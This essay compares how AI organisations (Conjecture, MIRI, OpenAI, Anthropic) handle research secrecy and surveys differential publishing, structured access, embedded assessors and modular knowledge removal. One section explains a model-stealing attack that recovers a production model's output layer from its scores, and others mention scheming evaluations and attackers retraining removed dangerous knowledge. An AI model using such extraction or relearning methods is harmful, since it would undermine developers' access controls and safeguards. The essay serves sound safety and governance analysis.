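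Declassifying a project is much harder than classifying it. The coordinator and every project member must agree to move it from secret to private. Every member must agree again to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must also approve.

When a release needs every member's agreement, it becomes less likely as the project grows. If each member independently has a 90% chance of favouring release, all five members of a small project will favour it 59% of the time, and all ten members of a larger one 35% of the time. Colleagues can persuade one another, so these figures are too low, but one stubborn person can still block a release indefinitely. A LessWrong reader of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* pointed out that the more people at the company know a secret, the harder it becomes to tell the rest.

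Conjecture staff who accidentally reveal a secret should tell the project leader and the coordinator before they go back to the people who heard it. The company promised to be lenient about mistakes, especially in the first months, but it dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including executives. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who already knew the secret can see how he decided. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides.

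Another reader thought this process would be too slow. He disliked decisions by consensus and expected the outside reviewers to take months over something that should take days. He suggested that the reviewers agree to answer within a month, and that the coordinator answer simple questions about sharing on the same day. Otherwise, a team might put off consulting three useful colleagues because getting permission was too much trouble. He also worried that Leahy would be the only person who knew every secret and would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. He suggested that two people know everything, which seems sensible and has little downside under the company's own formula.

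Conjecture's 2022 policy on sharing information was still on its website in August 2026. It still describes the outside reviewers as people the company was "in the process of reaching out to", and names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two others as examples. Conjecture had promised to review the policy every quarter, so either the reviews changed nothing in four years or the company stopped updating the public version. The page is good evidence of what Conjecture intended in 2022, but only weak evidence of what it does now.

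### MIRI's rule of non-disclosure

MIRI adopted a simpler and broader rule than Conjecture's, four years earlier. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that they would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

One of MIRI's main reasons for not sharing its unfinished ideas was that they weren't much use to anybody else, though it did not think they were especially dangerous. MIRI was doing what it calls deconfusion, which means finding the right concepts for a problem that people can't yet state clearly. Its best-known example is logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet. Engineers don't use logical induction, and it was never meant for them. Explaining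 half-finished work of this kind takes a lot of time, and MIRI had seen many readers misunderstand why it did the work at all.

The danger would come later, if the research succeeded. MIRI used two comparisons to show what success might look like. One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of two. This keeps rounding errors under control but doesn't make calculations faster, so nobody could use it to speed up AI. If alignment theory turned out like that, MIRI would want everyone to have it.

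Probability theory doesn't tell anyone how to build a program that recognises cats, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily. A good theory of alignment might advance capabilities in the same indirect way, and MIRI doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether it would. It concluded that it should be prepared to wait a long time before releasing some results. It added that this concern matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it.

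MIRI decided to keep its research private by default partly because it thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Several of them reported flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. They said they thought more freely and had broader discussions at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its risks only if someone wanted to publish it.

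This benefit is plausible, but the evidence is researchers' own accounts of their state of mind. People at a retreat also have fewer interruptions and more time together, and either could produce the same feeling.

MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit people, judge candidates and get outside feedback, and harder for donors to tell whether its work deserved money. It also expected that researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas, and that the secrecy would take effort to maintain. It still predicted "a significant net speed-up" in its own research.

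### What MIRI reported two years later

The speed-up did not happen. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had aimed to build AI that people could align, using foundations other than today's machine learning. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow.

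There is little evidence that secrecy caused the project's failure. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy could have made a flaw harder to find, since fewer people could have noticed it. But the project was extremely ambitious and might well have failed even if it had been public. MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that other people had published by then.

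MIRI had feared that secrecy would put donors off, but its biggest donor, the large foundation Open Philanthropy, was apparently willing to pay for research that the public couldn't see. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. A new organisation without MIRI's reputation probably couldn't count on similar support.

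MIRI made exceptions to its rule of keeping research private. Evan Hubinger joined on the understanding that his research would stay public by default, and he published a long comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI. Most of MIRI's other work stayed private, and it warned readers that what it did publish was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Much of its work therefore depends on explaining its views to as many people as possible, and its 2018 rule matters less than when secret research was its main activity.

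### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's 2018 Charter predicts how its publishing will change but gives no procedure for deciding what to share. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing most of its AI research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The passage doesn't say who should decide which of these two categories a piece of research belongs to, or what should happen when it belongs to both.

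The forecast was right that publishing would decrease. OpenAI stopped publishing the designs of its best models but released the step labels from its process supervision study and, later, gpt-oss-safeguard. However, a company protecting its products would have done much the same.

The Charter was still online in June 2026, although OpenAI had issued a newer statement of principles that April. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new document is vaguer. The Charter often uses phrases like "we commit" and "we expect", while the newer principles tend to make suggestions for the whole industry. In June, OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* described the safety of the most advanced models as a matter of both national security and public safety. National security gives the company another respectable reason to publish less, and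 one that outsiders would find especially hard to check.

In its 2023 "Core Views" essay, Anthropic divided its work into capabilities research, which it generally doesn't publish, and two kinds of alignment research, which it seemed to consider fine to publish. One kind develops methods for making models behave better, such as RLHF. The other studies how well those methods work and what happens inside models.

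A reader on the forum where Anthropic posted the essay pointed out that this division was too simple. He gave RLHF and Hyena as examples, and asked whether some alignment research should stay private too. Anthropic replied that it doesn't consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review.

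The reply is much more useful than the three categories because it applies to mixed cases, which are the difficult ones. But Anthropic thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what it considers safe to publish, so outsiders don't know who the reviewers are or what would lead them to reject a release. They also don't know whether the research harness that Anthropic released in August 2026 went through such a review.

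| | Conjecture, 2022 | MIRI, 2018 | OpenAI, 2018 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody decides | Secret, if it could conceivably help capabilities | Stays inside | No rule given | Capabilities work generally stays inside; no rule given for the rest |
| Who decides | Project members, the coordinator and outside reviewers | Not specified | Not specified | A formal review for hard cases |
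| What they weigh | Risk of bringing AGI closer | Specific safety benefit against possible capability uses | Safety and security | Safety benefit against capability risk |
| How to reverse it | Unanimous votes to release; the coordinator's agreement to restrict | A later decision to release | Not specified | Not public |
| After a leak | Lenient about mistakes; dismissal if deliberate | Not specified | Not specified | Not public |

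Most of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind's procedure comes from its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The newspaper's sources thought the company was most reluctant to release innovations that rivals could use, and papers that made its Gemini models look bad.

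In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in the paper itself. It also wanted research leaders to review those harms early in a project and praise staff who spot them. Conjecture follows the advice about timing by classifying a project on the first day. MIRI deliberately avoided early review because it thought this made researchers censor themselves. Neither approach fits the advice to discuss harms openly, because an honest account of how somebody could misuse a result is often the part most worth hiding.

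### One finding under three policies

Suppose an interpretability team wants to know why a model sometimes fails to follow a safety instruction from the start of a long conversation. The team discovers that an early layer marks a few hundred tokens, and that later attention heads attend to almost nothing else. When the early layer fails to mark the instruction, the model doesn't follow it. The team can therefore build a safety monitor that raises an alarm whenever the instruction isn't marked.

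It also suggests a cheaper attention mechanism. Ordinary attention takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons for a text of $n$ tokens. If each token looked only at $k$ marked ones, the total would be $nk$, and the saving would be a factor of

$$\frac{n^2/2}{nk} = \frac{n}{2k}$$

For a text of 64,000 tokens with 256 marked, that is 125 times fewer comparisons. The real saving would be smaller, because selecting the tokens to mark also takes computation and attention is only part of the model's total computation. The finding is invented, but it resembles how work on induction heads led to H3, except that here the team can see the capability use before publishing.

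At Conjecture, the researcher who notices the shortcut takes it to the project leader or to Leahy, and they probably split it off as a new secret project. The original study of forgotten instructions can stay public, as long as nobody mentions why the team became interested in marked tokens. Even saying that the company is looking at attention that uses less compute would break the policy. If the researcher meets someone at a conference who is working on the same idea, the researcher can listen but can't share what they know.

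The team can't publish the monitor without describing the marks, and anyone who understands the marks can work out the shortcut, so the monitor becomes secret too. The team could ask to whitelist one harmless fact, such as that models can lose track of early instructions, but that fact would still only be private. Releasing the rest requires the unanimous votes and the outside reviewers.

Under MIRI's 2018 rule, the result stays internal by default, and the researcher can discuss it with colleagues without first deciding how dangerous it is. Anyone who proposes publishing it must name a specific safety benefit, and the monitor provides one. MIRI would then weigh that benefit against the obvious capability use. It could also share the result with a few trusted safety groups and decide about everyone else later. MIRI admitted that waiting has a drawback, because another team may duplicate the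 work in the meantime.

Anthropic's original categories don't settle this case, because the explanation is alignment research and the shortcut is capabilities research. The later reply does apply, and the case is surely difficult enough for the formal review. The reviewers might approve a paper that describes the monitor without mentioning speed, but that would work only if readers didn't connect the two.

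Withholding the shortcut would also have different effects at the three organisations. If MIRI keeps it private, probably nobody will use it to build a faster model, since MIRI doesn't sell models. If Anthropic keeps it private, competitors can't use it but Anthropic's own engineers might, because Anthropic's reply covers only what leaves the company. Conjecture's "need to know" rule restricts internal use more, since engineers outside the project wouldn't hear about the shortcut unless the people on the list agreed to add them.

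If a leading developer is free to use a withheld result, withholding it matters much less to people who worry mainly about AI progress in general. People who think that developer is unusually careful might even see its private advantage as good. The three policies don't address this disagreement, although it may affect the outcome more than the choice between secret and private does.

### Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy

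An outsider who sees a company withhold an efficient training method can't learn much about its motives. Suppose the outsider starts out undecided about whether a company's secrecy is about safety or profit. A company concerned with safety might withhold the method 90% of the time, and one concerned with profit 95% of the time (these numbers are invented). After seeing it withheld, the outsider should put the probability of the safety motive at

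$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.95} \approx 49\%$$

which is almost exactly where they started.

Some decisions are better evidence of a company's motives. Suppose a company withholds a study showing that its own model is less safe than a rival's. A company concerned with safety might do this 10% of the time and one concerned with profit 60% of the time. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the safety motive drops to about 14%. The newspaper's claim about unflattering Gemini papers, if accurate, therefore matters more than the embargo. But outsiders rarely learn about suppressed papers. They mostly see the embarrassing results that companies do publish, such as Anthropic's investigations of its own models' misbehaviour, and these count in a company's favour.

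The length of a delay can also suggest why an organisation is withholding research. A lead over competitors shrinks within months, so a fixed six-month embargo on valuable research fits a commercial motive well. A method for building more powerful models would usually be about as dangerous six months later, so a short delay does little for safety unless someone uses the time to fix a problem, for example by repairing a weakness before describing how to exploit it. It therefore helps to ask what a company plans to do during the delay.

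Even at a small safety-focused company, it can be unclear whether secrecy serves safety or commercial interests. Conjecture's list of infohazards starts with code and techniques that train networks faster, which any AI company would treat as trade secrets. In Conjecture's favour, the list excludes reputational risks. MIRI had no products to protect, so it is the clearest case of secrecy for the sake of safety and focus. But even a nonprofit can benefit from secrecy, because outsiders can't criticise weak research they haven't seen. There is no sign that MIRI used secrecy this way, and it voluntarily announced its main failure.

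Outsiders may not know that an organisation is withholding information. Conjecture tells staff to admit that they are following an infohazard policy if someone asks them directly. Its list of best practices also advises them to avoid implying that infohazards exist and to steer the conversation towards other work. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but staff who avoid the subject well will seldom be asked about it directly.

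The best safeguard in any of these policies is Conjecture's plan for outside reviewers, who would hear the reasons for secrecy but have no stake in the company. They would consider only proposals to publish, though, so a company that wanted to misuse its policy could avoid review by never proposing to publish anything.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and include "responsible disclosure periods" for what they publish. People working inside the company have a much better chance of telling a safety reason from a commercial one, but nobody has asked the assessors to audit OpenAI's decisions about which research to publish.

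### What secrecy costs the people who work under it

When organisations describe the drawbacks of secrecy, they mostly mention lost feedback or slower recruitment. Secrecy also limits what researchers can say to the people they see every day.

A researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that more of the research became secret as people there came to expect AGI sooner. The researcher learned almost nothing about many colleagues' projects. Management told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would introduce people with similar projects.

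The author also recalls being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that public discussion could bring it closer. Complaining about the restrictions was hard because it meant talking about the organisation.

This account is one person's memory of a painful time, and MIRI's side disputes parts of it. A reply quoted in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* calls many of the claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". The account also describes a serious mental health crisis that had several possible causes, and it can't show how much secrecy contributed. The events happened before MIRI announced its policy in 2018, so they are poor evidence of how that policy worked.

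The account is still useful because it describes a restriction that undermines MIRI's best argument for secrecy. MIRI wanted researchers to share ideas with colleagues first and assess the risks later. If secrecy also keeps colleagues from talking to one another, they lose the free discussion that was supposed to make up for the lack of outside feedback. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a forum post, lists this internal separation among the risks of secrecy, since people in silos can lose sight of the project's overall purpose.

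Conjecture chose both kinds of separation and openly acknowledged the strain. Most of its staff were young immigrants who did much of their socialising with coworkers, often by talking about their projects, which people on secret projects could no longer do. The company also advised staff not to tell their romantic partners about secret projects, partly because every colleague would otherwise have to worry about everyone else's partner. By default, people on secret or private projects were supposed to share information aloud rather than in writing, which must make it easier to forget why a team decided something.

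The company had both a humane and a practical reason to care about this. It thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak, and that the risk was higher for long or frightening projects and for people whose main work was secret. It considered, but did not promise, giving everyone some public work or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project so that the researcher had someone to talk to. It also wrote that the emotional difficulty "should be embraced", and that by default it should avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets.

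Other organisations could copy one idea from Conjecture's policy with almost no effort. Conjecture wanted people to face no social penalty for keeping a secret and gain no prestige from knowing one, so a junior engineer might have access to something that a senior one didn't. A person who refuses to answer a colleague's question can seem rude or self-important if there is no written policy they can point to.

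Secrecy limits where employees can raise concerns about a project. Conjecture asks staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy, and it directs anyone with concerns to senior management or to one of two colleagues who volunteered to listen. An employee who worries that a secret project is dangerous, or that the secrecy is really about money, has to tell people who may have approved the project.

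Secrecy can also affect researchers after they leave. When MIRI abandoned its main secret project in 2020, some of the staff who had worked on it moved on to other jobs. Researchers usually show new employers what they have published, but these people had spent up to three years on work they mostly couldn't show. MIRI had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to evaluate people it wanted to hire, and other employers would presumably have had the same trouble evaluating people from MIRI.

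## What can be shared with some people but not with everyone?

A team whose result is too risky to publish can still send it to a few people who would use it well. Hobbhahn and Chan advised this in 2023 and called it differential publishing.

Publishing comes in degrees, from emailing a draft to one colleague to promoting a finished paper on social media. Authors don't fully control how widely their work spreads. For example, Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, circulated widely among academics because his thread about it went viral.

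The main objection in 2023 was that the infrastructure for sharing work this way didn't exist. Bushnaq said that researchers at different organisations had hardly any way to talk with some security and trust. Payor wanted people to keep ideas within a "local cluster", and another participant asked how that would work outside a single organisation. Payor admitted he mostly meant a single research group. He suggested a private version of LessWrong where authors choose their readers, who would sign a promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but said he couldn't picture it working.

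A reader's promise not to use a draft for capabilities work would be very hard to enforce. If the reader designs a better architecture two years later, nobody can show whether the idea came from the draft. Readers also change jobs, and someone who was a safe choice at a nonprofit may be working on training efficiency at a large company within a year. Soares's closed network and Conjecture's "private" level both have this problem.

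### GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February, OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

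Before releasing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI gave several outside research groups early access to the larger versions to study the risks. One group tested whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

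Other people trained their own versions before the last stage. Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, trained one as a student and decided not to release it. Two researchers from Brown University released theirs two days after OpenAI's August stage, and estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and the fears about it now look exaggerated. But OpenAI didn't know that in February 2019, and it could still have stopped the release after any stage. The episode showed that a developer can gather useful evidence by releasing a model in stages, but only until somebody else builds an equivalent model.

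Staged release also requires work that has a smaller version to release first. For example, a team with a new set of sparse autoencoders could release the ones for a small model and watch what people do with them before releasing the rest. A discovery like induction heads can't be staged this way because the idea has no smaller version.

### Structured access

A developer can let people use a tool without giving them a copy. Toby Shevlane called this "structured access" in a 2022 paper. With a chatbot, for example, users send text to a company's servers and get text back. The company can choose who gets access, record what they do, and cut them off.

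Researchers can get more access to models than ordinary customers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups tested for long-horizon autonomy, scheming and offensive cybersecurity, among other things.

Interpretability researchers also need activations, which a text-only service doesn't return. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets people read and change the activations of large open-weights models remotely. A company could build a similar service for a closed model. If Anthropic did this for Claude, outsiders could test its explanations of how Claude works.

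The trouble is that richer access leaks more. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last step of a language model turns an internal list $h$ of $d$ numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\ell = W h$$

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but $h$ is much shorter, so the scores in $\ell$ always lie in a space with only $d$ dimensions. An outsider who collects more than $d$ of these score lists can count the dimensions to find the model's internal width, and then recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates. For two small OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. OpenAI changed its service after the researchers reported the attack.

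They recovered only one layer, but an outsider who could read the activations at every layer would have the inputs and outputs needed to train an imitation of each one. The provider can reduce this risk by vetting users, limiting their queries or returning only summaries, but each of these slows the research. The provider can also see every query, which is awkward for a researcher investigating the provider's failures.

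### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Another option is to send the researchers to the model. The most relevant example is Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI, because Goodfire makes interpretability tools. The arrangement is one of four embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026.

According to OpenAI's description, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

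Goodfire's announcement similarly says its staff will have "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises this as the vaguest of the four descriptions. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, says the focus is "model forensics", which means examining a model's internal computations during training for problems that ordinary monitoring misses. It adds that Goodfire plans to publish part of the results gradually.

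OpenAI gets the findings first, and the public gets whatever Goodfire later publishes. This is a sensible way to fix a dangerous model quickly, but it doesn't keep a dual-use tool away from capability developers. Debugging a training run sometimes makes the model safer and sometimes just rescues an expensive run. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

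The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI held acquisition talks with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand last summer's security breaches. IT之家 says that Goodfire's managers expected to do better by staying independent and selling to several developers, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in the company in 2025. A confidentiality agreement can stop Goodfire's staff from repeating what they saw at OpenAI, but it can't easily stop them from getting better at building a tool that OpenAI's rivals will also want to buy.

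The terms for two of the other assessors are much more detailed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and won't accept payment. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, a term worth copying because it lets someone other than the company's managers see what the public can't.

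Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused.

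Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

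Assessors also depend on employees being willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three people from its safety department. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited in. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It's hard to tell from outside who is right, but an employee who has read about the case will probably hesitate to volunteer anything to an assessor.

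### Sharing between competitors

AI companies also share some safety information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

These are mostly warnings. If one company finds a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, it loses little by telling them, and it benefits if the industry avoids a scandal. A company has much less reason to share a training method that makes its own model both safer and better. The forum's members are also some of the world's strongest capability developers, so sending them a risky insight would defeat the purpose of differential publishing.

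Competitors can share access too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic's reason, quoted in VentureBeat, was that designing test scenarios involves too many choices for a single team to explore. Both companies published their results, so outsiders also benefited. Each could let the other test its models without explaining how it had trained them.

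Companies that don't trust one another can share their secrets with an intermediary instead. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what METR could disclose, and METR published a joint report. But readers have to trust that the companies didn't block the most important parts.

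### Sharing between rival states

Governments face a harder version of this problem, because a rival state may use shared research for weapons or surveillance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reviews why states have cooperated on strategic technologies in the past, using cooperation between the United States and China on AI as a case study. It then looks for the safest areas of safety research to work on together, based on whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm.

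The two areas that came out best were verification, meaning ways to check that somebody is keeping an agreement, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling a risky model.

An example shows why verification does well. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size, and each keeps a sealed record of what its chips have done. Inspectors choose some segments of the record at random, rerun them in a secure room and compare the results. If a country has falsified a fraction $f$ of the segments and the inspectors check $k$, the chance that they catch it is about

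$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If 5% of the segments are falsified, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified segment. The two countries can design this procedure together without either learning how to train a better model. The inspectors may see sensitive data during the checks, so that data must not leave the secure room.

A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is dangerous to share. The questions show what a weapon-maker needs to know, and a rival would learn from the results which models are good at giving this help.

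The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 set of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 11 countries, is somewhat more optimistic. It argues that certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations may serve everyone's interests while offering little competitive advantage. It compares this to rival aircraft makers sharing safety information because a crash damages confidence in flying generally.

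The aircraft comparison works best for standards and accident reports. It's weaker for the tools that alignment researchers mostly publish, because an AI developer might use someone else's interpretability results to build a better model, whereas reading Airbus's accident reports doesn't help Boeing build a faster plane. Neither document singles out interpretability or alignment training as an area where rivals could easily share work.

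### Releasing a model with parts removed

Besides restricting who gets a full release, a developer can give everyone a model without the parts it considers too risky to share. AE Studio, a software and alignment research company, worked with Anthropic on a method for this called GRAM. GRAM trains the model to store knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology or cyberattack techniques in separate modules, which the developer can remove before releasing the weights.

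An earlier Anthropic method, selective gradient masking, shows how this kind of separation can work. The researchers divide the model's parameters into a general part, $\theta_g$, and a part for the dangerous subject, $\theta_d$. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the second part changes:

$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_d} L, \qquad \theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g$$

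Here $L$ is the model's prediction error and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. On text labelled as ordinary, training switches off the dangerous part, so the general part learns to predict that text without it. Before release, the developer sets $\theta_d$ to zero.

In one experiment, researchers used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The model was very small, so this result only suggests that the idea could work on a useful one.

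For the newer method, AE Studio (2026) reports that a single modular model matched several models trained separately from scratch, at every size tested. This could save a lot of money, because a developer could in principle produce $2^k$ versions from one training run with $k$ removable modules, or 16 versions with four modules. It could release the version without the dangerous modules and offer vetted virologists structured access to the one with the virology module.

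AE Studio also says that the stripped model behaved as if it had never learned the removed material, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. These claims come from a press release by a company promoting the method, so they deserve some caution. But even if they are right, a model that never learned virology can still learn it. An attacker with enough virology papers could train the model on them, and one with a protocol could paste it into the prompt and ask for help. Removing knowledge works best when the knowledge is scarce and the attacker doesn't have it.

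Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the research on 27 July 2026 in "Our position on open-weights models". AE Studio quotes him as writing that whether open models pose an increased risk, and whether anyone can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He also wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models. Testing before deciding seems right, provided the tests happen before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Anthropic sells a closed model that competes with open ones, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, though its position is milder than that interest might suggest.

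Modular training separates dangerous knowledge from general ability, but it doesn't solve the harder problem for people publishing alignment tools, which is separating safety research from capability research. A model with the dangerous knowledge removed can still write code, and a competitor can still study its architecture.

Putting AI research skill in a separate module would probably be much harder than doing the same for virology, which is a fairly distinct subject with its own papers and vocabulary. Building better models mostly takes programming, mathematics and careful experimentation. Customers are paying for those skills, and alignment researchers who use AI agents need the agents to have them too.

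The method could still help safety research indirectly by making developers willing to release the weights of stronger models. Outsiders could then run their interpretability tools on models closer to the frontier, though they couldn't use the released versions to study how a model represents the knowledge that the developer removed.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Who is excluded | How it leaks | Who can check the results |
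|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted readers | Newcomers and people without contacts | A reader talks, or changes jobs | The readers, if they have time |
| Staged release | Most people, for a while | Someone else builds it first | Partners at first, then anyone |
| Structured access | Anyone the provider refuses | Users reconstruct parts from the outputs | Approved users, while the service runs |
| Embedded researchers | Everyone outside the company | Staff take know-how to the next client | The embedded team, and sometimes a board committee |
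| Sharing between companies | Universities, nonprofits and non-members | Members use it in their own products | Other members, or an intermediary |
| Sharing between states | The public and other countries | A rival applies it elsewhere | Inspectors from each side |
| Removing modules | People who need the removed knowledge | Someone trains it back in | Anyone, but only for the released version |

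A dual-use interpretability result should be kept from capability developers, but few of these options do that. Embedded research and sharing between companies give them the result directly. Staged release only delays their access, and removing a module doesn't hinder them much. The two remaining options are trusted readers, whose promises are hard to enforce, and structured access, which works only if the tool's owner is willing to turn away capability developers, its most obvious customers.

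Structured access also helps when a team wants to withhold software but let others check the team's claims. For example, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Outsiders could pick 500 poles at random and send the list to Goodfire, which would return a label for each without releasing its labelling software. Since Qwen3-32B has open weights, the outsiders could then run the model and judge whether the labels fit. If the true figure is 90%, a sample of 500 would usually give a result within three percentage points of it.
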